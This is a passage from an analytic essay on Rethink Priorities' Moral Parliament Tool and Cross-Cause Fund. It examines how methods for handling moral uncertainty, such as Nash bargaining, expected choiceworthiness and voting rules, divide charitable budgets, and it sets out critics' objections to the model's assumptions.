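The fallback is what each side gets if they fail to agree, which here is 5. Nash's rule multiplies the two sides' gains over the fallback and picks the deal with the highest product. Funding the third project gives (8 − 5) × (8 − 5) = 9, and no other division gives more. Multiplying favours equal gains. For example, the rule prefers a deal that gains each side 4 to one that gains them 2 and 6, because the products are 16 and 12, even though both deals have a total gain of 8.

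Multiplying also removes the need for an exchange rate between the worldviews' scores. If the second worldview's scores were all 1,000 times larger, every product would be 1,000 times larger too, so the same deal would win.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compared Nash's product with a simple sum as ways of combining the preferences of different groups, and participants strongly preferred the allocations based on the product. This is some evidence for using the product among people who disagree, but weaker evidence about how one person should treat her own doubts.

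Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the result of bargaining depends heavily on the fallback. Theories in one person's head don't actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, and someone has to choose the fallback. A bad choice can let an unlikely theory determine the outcome. Suppose a theory with 99% credence scores option A at 1,001, option B at 1,000 and the fallback at 0. A theory with 1% credence scores A at 0, B at 1 and the fallback at 0. Even when Nash's rule gives more weight to the likelier theory, it selects B, which that theory scores almost as high as A and far above the fallback.

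Under the tool's fallback, a worldview with 99% of the seats would still control 99% of the money, which gives it some protection. But its delegates might make large concessions if they thought the other side would spend its 1% on something disastrous.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that bargaining explains why people like to split donations. If value is proportional to spending, Nash's rule ranks dividing a budget equally the same as tossing a coin to decide which charity gets all of it, because both options have the same expected value according to each theory. Few people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss.

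A third worry is how much to decide at once. In one example, Jenny gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce extinction risk or to help local homeless people. The donation matters far more under utilitarianism, and the killing far more under common-sense morality. If she settles both questions together, the bargaining solution is to kill nobody and fund work on extinction risk, which is nearly the best outcome on both theories. If she takes them one at a time, there is nothing to trade, and she should toss a coin for each. A foundation could run into the same problem by holding a separate parliament for each of its programmes.

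Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both questions at once, so she should. By the same reasoning, the foundation should normally have one parliament decide its whole budget. Maximising expected choiceworthiness mostly avoids the difficulty, as long as the theories treat the choices as independent.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published 2024 version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they considered it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

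### Diminishing returns

By default, the tool assumes diminishing returns, so each further dollar given to a project does less good than the one before. Users can make the decline steeper or gentler, or switch it off. The setting affects every method, but its effect is easiest to see with expected choiceworthiness, which tends to put the whole budget into one project without diminishing returns.

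Suppose, as an illustration, that the good a project does grows with the square root of its funding, so that four times the money does twice as much good. In the two-worldview case, expected choiceworthiness would then split the grant about 55-45 between vaccine research (0.334) and antivirals (0.305), instead of giving research everything because of a small difference in scores. Rethink Priorities reports a similar result for the larger healthcare parliament, where expected choiceworthiness with diminishing returns gives only a slight majority of the money to the vaccine projects.

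One forum reader was puzzled that expected choiceworthiness did not put 100% into one option, then noticed that the setting was on. He asked whether any philosophical argument supported using such a curve when comparing moral theories. The natural justification comes from how charities spend money, not from the moral theories. A charity uses its best opportunities first, so its millionth dollar may do less than its first. The setting therefore makes sense for a foundation large enough to exhaust those opportunities.

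Diminishing returns are a poor reason for the donor with $10,000 to split her money, because her gift would barely change what a large charity can do with its next dollar. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat Jane's returns as constant for this reason. If the donor leaves the default of diminishing returns on, the tool may recommend a mixed portfolio because of a decline that her gift is too small to cause. She might still prefer a mixture, but the justification would have to come from a method such as Moral Marketplace.

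The choice of method matters much less to someone who is certain of one moral theory, like the forum reader who saw no use for the tool in his own giving. The team replied that such certainty is easier to justify about one's own values than about objective moral truths, and that even people with little uncertainty may discover surprising implications of their views. For example, a view with 5% of the seats controls 5% of the budget under Moral Marketplace, but under expected choiceworthiness it may control none of the budget or, if its scores are high enough, all of it.

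## What the tool has recommended, and how stable the answers are

In 2024, Rethink Priorities demonstrated the tool by modelling the effective altruism community. The team based the parliament's seats on the movement's 2019 survey, which asked people which moral view they identified with most. About 67% chose utilitarianism, 12% another form of consequentialism, 8% virtue ethics, 3.5% deontology (the ethics of duty) and 9.5% something else. Of the utilitarians, 58% leaned towards the classical version, which counts pleasure and pain equally, and 25% towards negative utilitarianism.

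Utilitarians of various kinds therefore got two thirds of the seats, and negative utilitarians got a quarter of those. The largest blocs went to Total Utilitarianism and Total Welfarist Consequentialism, which both value present and future individuals equally. Smaller blocs went to consequentialists who focus on the near term, on people already alive, or on avoiding risk. The last third went to worldviews further from utilitarianism. Many of these seats went to Egalitarianism, to represent the members who work mainly on the treatment of animals. No survey answer corresponds to that group, so the team set the size of its bloc by judgement. The survey also recorded only one view per person, so it doesn't show how unsure each person was.

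The delegates had nine hypothetical projects to choose from. Three were in global health and development (tuberculosis treatment, direct cash transfers and the just treatment of humans), three in animal welfare (Lawyers for Chickens, shrimp welfare and Happier Animals Now) and three in global catastrophic risk (the Cassandra Fund, pandemics and AI).

| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Global catastrophic risk |
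| Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | All three cause areas, with little for the standard global health projects |
| Moral Marketplace | The widest spread |
| Nash bargaining | Much the same as Moral Marketplace |

My Favourite Theory follows the largest bloc, whose delegates like large-scale projects and don't mind if most of the benefits come in the future. This result partly depends on how the team counted worldviews. If it had divided the same delegates among four worldviews instead of two, Egalitarianism might have held the most seats.

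Shrimp welfare does well under two very different methods, one that averages scores and one that uses only rankings. But it also has the weakest inputs, since the Moral Weight Project's interval for a shrimp's welfare range runs from zero to more than a human's.

### A tenfold change in one project

The team also used the Cassandra Fund to test how much the answers depend on a project's scale. By default the fund's scale is more than ten times that of the shrimp project, yet it ranks first under no worldview and sixth under Total Utilitarianism. In a parliament with equal seats for every worldview, it did badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the team made the fund's scale ten times larger, it did well under many more worldviews and under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but still not under approval voting.

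The Nash bargaining result changed because multiplying one project's score by ten raises that project relative to the others under each worldview, whereas multiplying all of one worldview's scores by ten has no effect. The approval voting result is harder to change because very high scores from a few worldviews can't make up for a lack of approval from others.

Two careful people could easily differ by more than a factor of ten about the value of averting a catastrophe. The chance of success also matters. The team found that if the Cassandra Fund has no downsides and a 10% chance of success, about half the worldviews rank it first even when its scale is fairly modest. The team concluded that, for the moral views popular among effective altruists, the main factual uncertainties matter at least as much as moral uncertainty.

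### Davis's exercise

In July 2025, Davis ran the tool on several sets of beliefs. One gave equal credence to every worldview, another left out Nietzscheanism, a third kept only the consequentialist worldviews, and a fourth gave uneven credences to popular theories. Each run included three projects from each cause area. For the same set of beliefs, the tool could allocate at least 75% of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it, to global health, animal welfare or global catastrophic risk, depending on the allocation method.

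Davis then added a tenth project, which aimed to reduce the worst pest management practices. In the consequentialist run, this changed the Borda result substantially and the other results slightly. He says he added the project just to see what would happen, and suspects that other additions would have larger effects.

In an invented example of how this can happen under Borda voting, three delegates prefer project A to project B and two prefer B to A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. Then project C is added, and the three rank the projects A-B-C while the two rank them B-C-A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 6 points and B gets 7, so B wins even though no delegate has changed their mind about A and B.

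Davis infers that nobody should be confident that any one cause area is best. Disagreement between methods supports this conclusion only if we don't know which method is right. He argues that we don't, because philosophers mostly test these methods on thought experiments, every method has some implication that seems wrong, and people disagree about which implications are bad enough to rule a method out. Effective altruists tend to distrust a single randomised trial until others replicate it, and he thinks a philosophical argument for expected choiceworthiness is weaker evidence than such a trial. He takes this as a reason to diversify, but doesn't defend that step at length.

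The methods disagreed even in the consequentialist run, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to people with less settled moral views. Someone convinced of one method could more plausibly dismiss the disagreement, but Davis answers that most methods still leave important choices open. Bargaining, for example, doesn't settle how hard a worldview should bargain. A worldview with extreme preferences could eventually compromise, like a coalition partner, or refuse anything short of total victory, like a terrorist, and the choice would change the budget.

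The exercise is good evidence that recommendations are sensitive to the method. It is weaker evidence for a balanced split, because it doesn't show that the methods deserve similar credence. Someone who rejects Borda voting because adding a project can reverse its result may ignore what it recommends. Giving every worldview equal credence isn't neutral either, since it depends on which worldviews the team included. Davis also grants that strong enough factual beliefs could make one cause area dominate. For instance, if everyone were certain to die next year whatever we did, protecting the long-term future would have little value.

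Every project in the tool looks promising to at least one worldview, but he thinks some charities can still be ruled out. A charity that pursues the same goal as another, but less efficiently, would lose to it under any method.

### A parliament for building the movement

Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* later applied the tool to strategy, with delegates deciding how to spend money on growing effective altruism. The delegates disagree about risk, about which causes members should work on, and about whether to seek many members or fewer, more committed ones.

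The four worldviews are Mass Movement, which favors large numbers of people across many causes; AI Elites, which favors a small, committed group working mainly on AI safety; Broad Elite, which favors committed people in many fields; and Mainstream Philanthropy, which favors caution and appeal to ordinary donors. The options are AI safety videos, an advertising campaign for a giving pledge, groups at elite universities, fellowships for people moving into AI safety, and work with the press.

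The team had no reliable data on how many people such projects attract or how committed those people become. It therefore gave all five projects similar scales, called that assumption unrealistic, and declined to endorse the model's conclusions. This is the closest the tool has come to addressing a decision about building the field of AI safety, and it provides a template but no recommendation. The team was sensible to withhold a recommendation, given how a tenfold change affected the Cassandra Fund.

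### From hypothetical projects to real money

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them using a model developed from the parliament. Donors can apply a version of the model to their own beliefs using the Donor Compass, a quiz with four main questions and an advanced mode.

| | Moral Parliament Tool, 2024 | Cross-Cause Fund at launch, 2026 |
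|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 19 hypothetical projects | Eight real funds |
| Worldviews | Chosen by the user | 14, with credences set by the team |
| Time | People alive now, soon or later | Six periods, from 0–5 years to 500 years and beyond |
| Risk | Set for each worldview | Eight risk profiles |
| Method | The user picks one of eight | Weighted average of nine |
| Budget | Divided among the chosen projects | An assumed $200 million, in steps of $2 million |

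Two of the eight funds work on global health: GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund. Three work on animal welfare: the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two funds of the Navigation Fund. The other three, which work on catastrophic risks, are Sentinel Bio for biosecurity and Longview Philanthropy's funds for nuclear weapons policy and for AI safety.

For each fund, the team estimates the effects in every time period under every risk profile, which gives a grid of 48 cells. The model then applies each worldview's moral weights and time-period weights to these estimates. Each of the nine methods divides the whole budget, and the model averages the resulting splits, weighted by the team's credence in each method. In effect, each method gets a share of the budget, as each worldview does in Moral Marketplace. This partly builds in a mixed portfolio, because the final split will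 be mixed whenever the methods allocate money to different funds.

The assumed budget also encourages a mixture, because $200 million is large enough for diminishing returns to push money from one fund to the next. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first payout was a little over $700,000, less than half of a single $2 million step, but the team divided it using the split for $200 million. That makes more sense if the team expects the fund to grow or regards its donors as part of a much larger pool.

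A reader of the launch announcement put the share for animal welfare at 46%, leaving 54% for global health and catastrophic risks together. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes the large animal share to the number of animals, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. The team advises donors to treat the split as its best current answer and says many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible. The Cross-Cause Fund's homepage lists each fund's current percentage.

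### Why the AI fund's score is fragile

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example in which changing one setting redirects an entire $10 million budget. The example uses a worldview in which only humans matter and the far future has some weight. All the money goes to Sentinel Bio if the setting is neutral about risk, but to GiveWell if it is sceptical of the most optimistic outcomes.

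| Fund | Score, neutral about risk | Score, sceptical of the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview, nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview, AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The sceptical profile gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, the weight falls quickly, to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, a 0.5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 10 − 5 = 5. The sceptical profile removes nearly all the good, which is in the top 1% of outcomes, but keeps all the harm, so the score becomes about −5.

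The two AI scores imply that the best outcomes add about 2.8 × 10³¹ to that fund's neutral score, and that everything else, including the chance of making things worse, subtracts almost as much. If the best outcomes were only about 4% less valuable or less likely, the neutral score would fall to zero. For Sentinel Bio, the reduction would have to be more than 95%. The case for the AI fund in this example therefore depends on knowing the balance between success and backfire to within a few per cent, and nobody has estimates that precise.

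The same document also gives the example of someone with 80% credence in the sceptical worldview and 20% in the neutral one. If the money is divided between the worldviews by credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. Under expected choiceworthiness, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far more than GiveWell's 20,000.

### Objections to the new model

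Much of the discussion under the launch announcement concerned the far future. A reader asked whether the split would change if the period after 500 years got any weight, and Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities agreed that it could. In the worked example, funds that reduce extinction risk have effects after 500 years of around 10³² years of human life, so even a weight of 10⁻²⁷ would put Sentinel Bio ahead of GiveWell for a risk-neutral worldview.

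Duffy replied that the 14 worldviews limit the damage, because five of them, which together hold 30% of the credence, ignore everything after 100 years. If each worldview spends its own share of the money, these five control 30% of it, but under expected choiceworthiness the other worldviews can outweigh them. Duffy also acknowledged that the model largely assumes a "time of perils", in which extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall if humanity survives. If the risk stayed high, surviving the present danger would be worth much less, because a later one would probably cause extinction anyway.

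Another reader, Vasco Grilo, objected to the quiz's options for animals. The lowest option is that only humans matter, and the next gives a shrimp 0.1% of a human's moral weight. Someone who thinks moral weight should be proportional to the number of neurons would give a shrimp about a millionth of a human's weight, a thousand times less than that option, so no answer fits their view. Davis replied that early testers had wanted a simple quiz and that people with detailed views should use the advanced mode. That helps Grilo, but not a donor who has a rougher version of a similar view and picks the nearest answer. The gap matters because, according to the team, small changes in the weights of invertebrates can substantially shift the animal welfare allocation.

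Grilo also thought the model was inconsistent because it leaves out effects on soil animals as too uncertain, yet includes effects more than 500 years away. Better conditions for hens change how much feed and land farmers use, which might affect ants and termites in the soil more than it affects the hens. Duffy said that researchers have ways of modelling extinction risk and broadly agree that reducing it is good, whereas nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad. Laing would have modelled neither.

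Another criticism was that AI might soon make today's animal charities irrelevant. To allow for such changes, the model at launch cut the cost-effectiveness of everything except AI safety work by 40%. Davis said he chose the figure using his own judgement, after informally asking several people who work on AI or on setting priorities among causes. He also said that raising it to 90% would give AI little more money and would lower the total for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. AI would gain little partly because, as in the worked example, a worldview that gives the AI fund a negative score won't support it however poor the alternatives become.

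Laing was mainly concerned about the researchers. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank their interests based on their published work, and concluded that half had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. Davis replied that the people Laing had assessed were not the main contributors, that the project's leader had begun her career in global health research, and that critics should identify specific choices they thought were wrong. Laing answered that the fund's website had led him to that team, and that a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices can be skewed without containing any obvious mistake.

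Both have a point. Published assumptions let outsiders test for bias, but few people have time to check hundreds of them, and Laing noted that no other group is doing comparable work. Rethink Priorities' funding deserves at least as much attention as its researchers' careers, because six of the eight funds belong to organisations that have given it grants. It discloses this, and says that it assesses the funds independently and has no role in their grant decisions.

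Laing also complained that Rethink Priorities answers criticism well but rarely changes anything. The current model, described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, is some evidence against that. During the launch discussion, Davis said he could imagine a different AI adjustment for nuclear and biosecurity work. Each fund now has its own AI adjustment, which can raise the fund's score as well as lower it. Duffy had wanted to separate doubts about predicting the far future from the view that future people don't matter, and the model now has a separate setting for those doubts. It also has six methods now, down from nine.

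Specific questions have also led to corrections. After the first payout, Grilo asked how the team had estimated the number of hens helped per dollar by The Humane League, which campaigns against cages. Duffy explained that she had started with the charity's own figure of 2 hens, multiplied it by 6 to 15 because campaigns make reforms happen sooner, and then cut the result by 70% as a rough guess at how much less new money achieves. She had combined this with an outside estimate of 2 to 44 hens to get about 10, with a range of 3.6 to 29. While checking, she found that Rethink Priorities had published the top of the range as 22, and corrected it. Grilo then asked whether the outside estimate should be cut as well, since it too described past spending.
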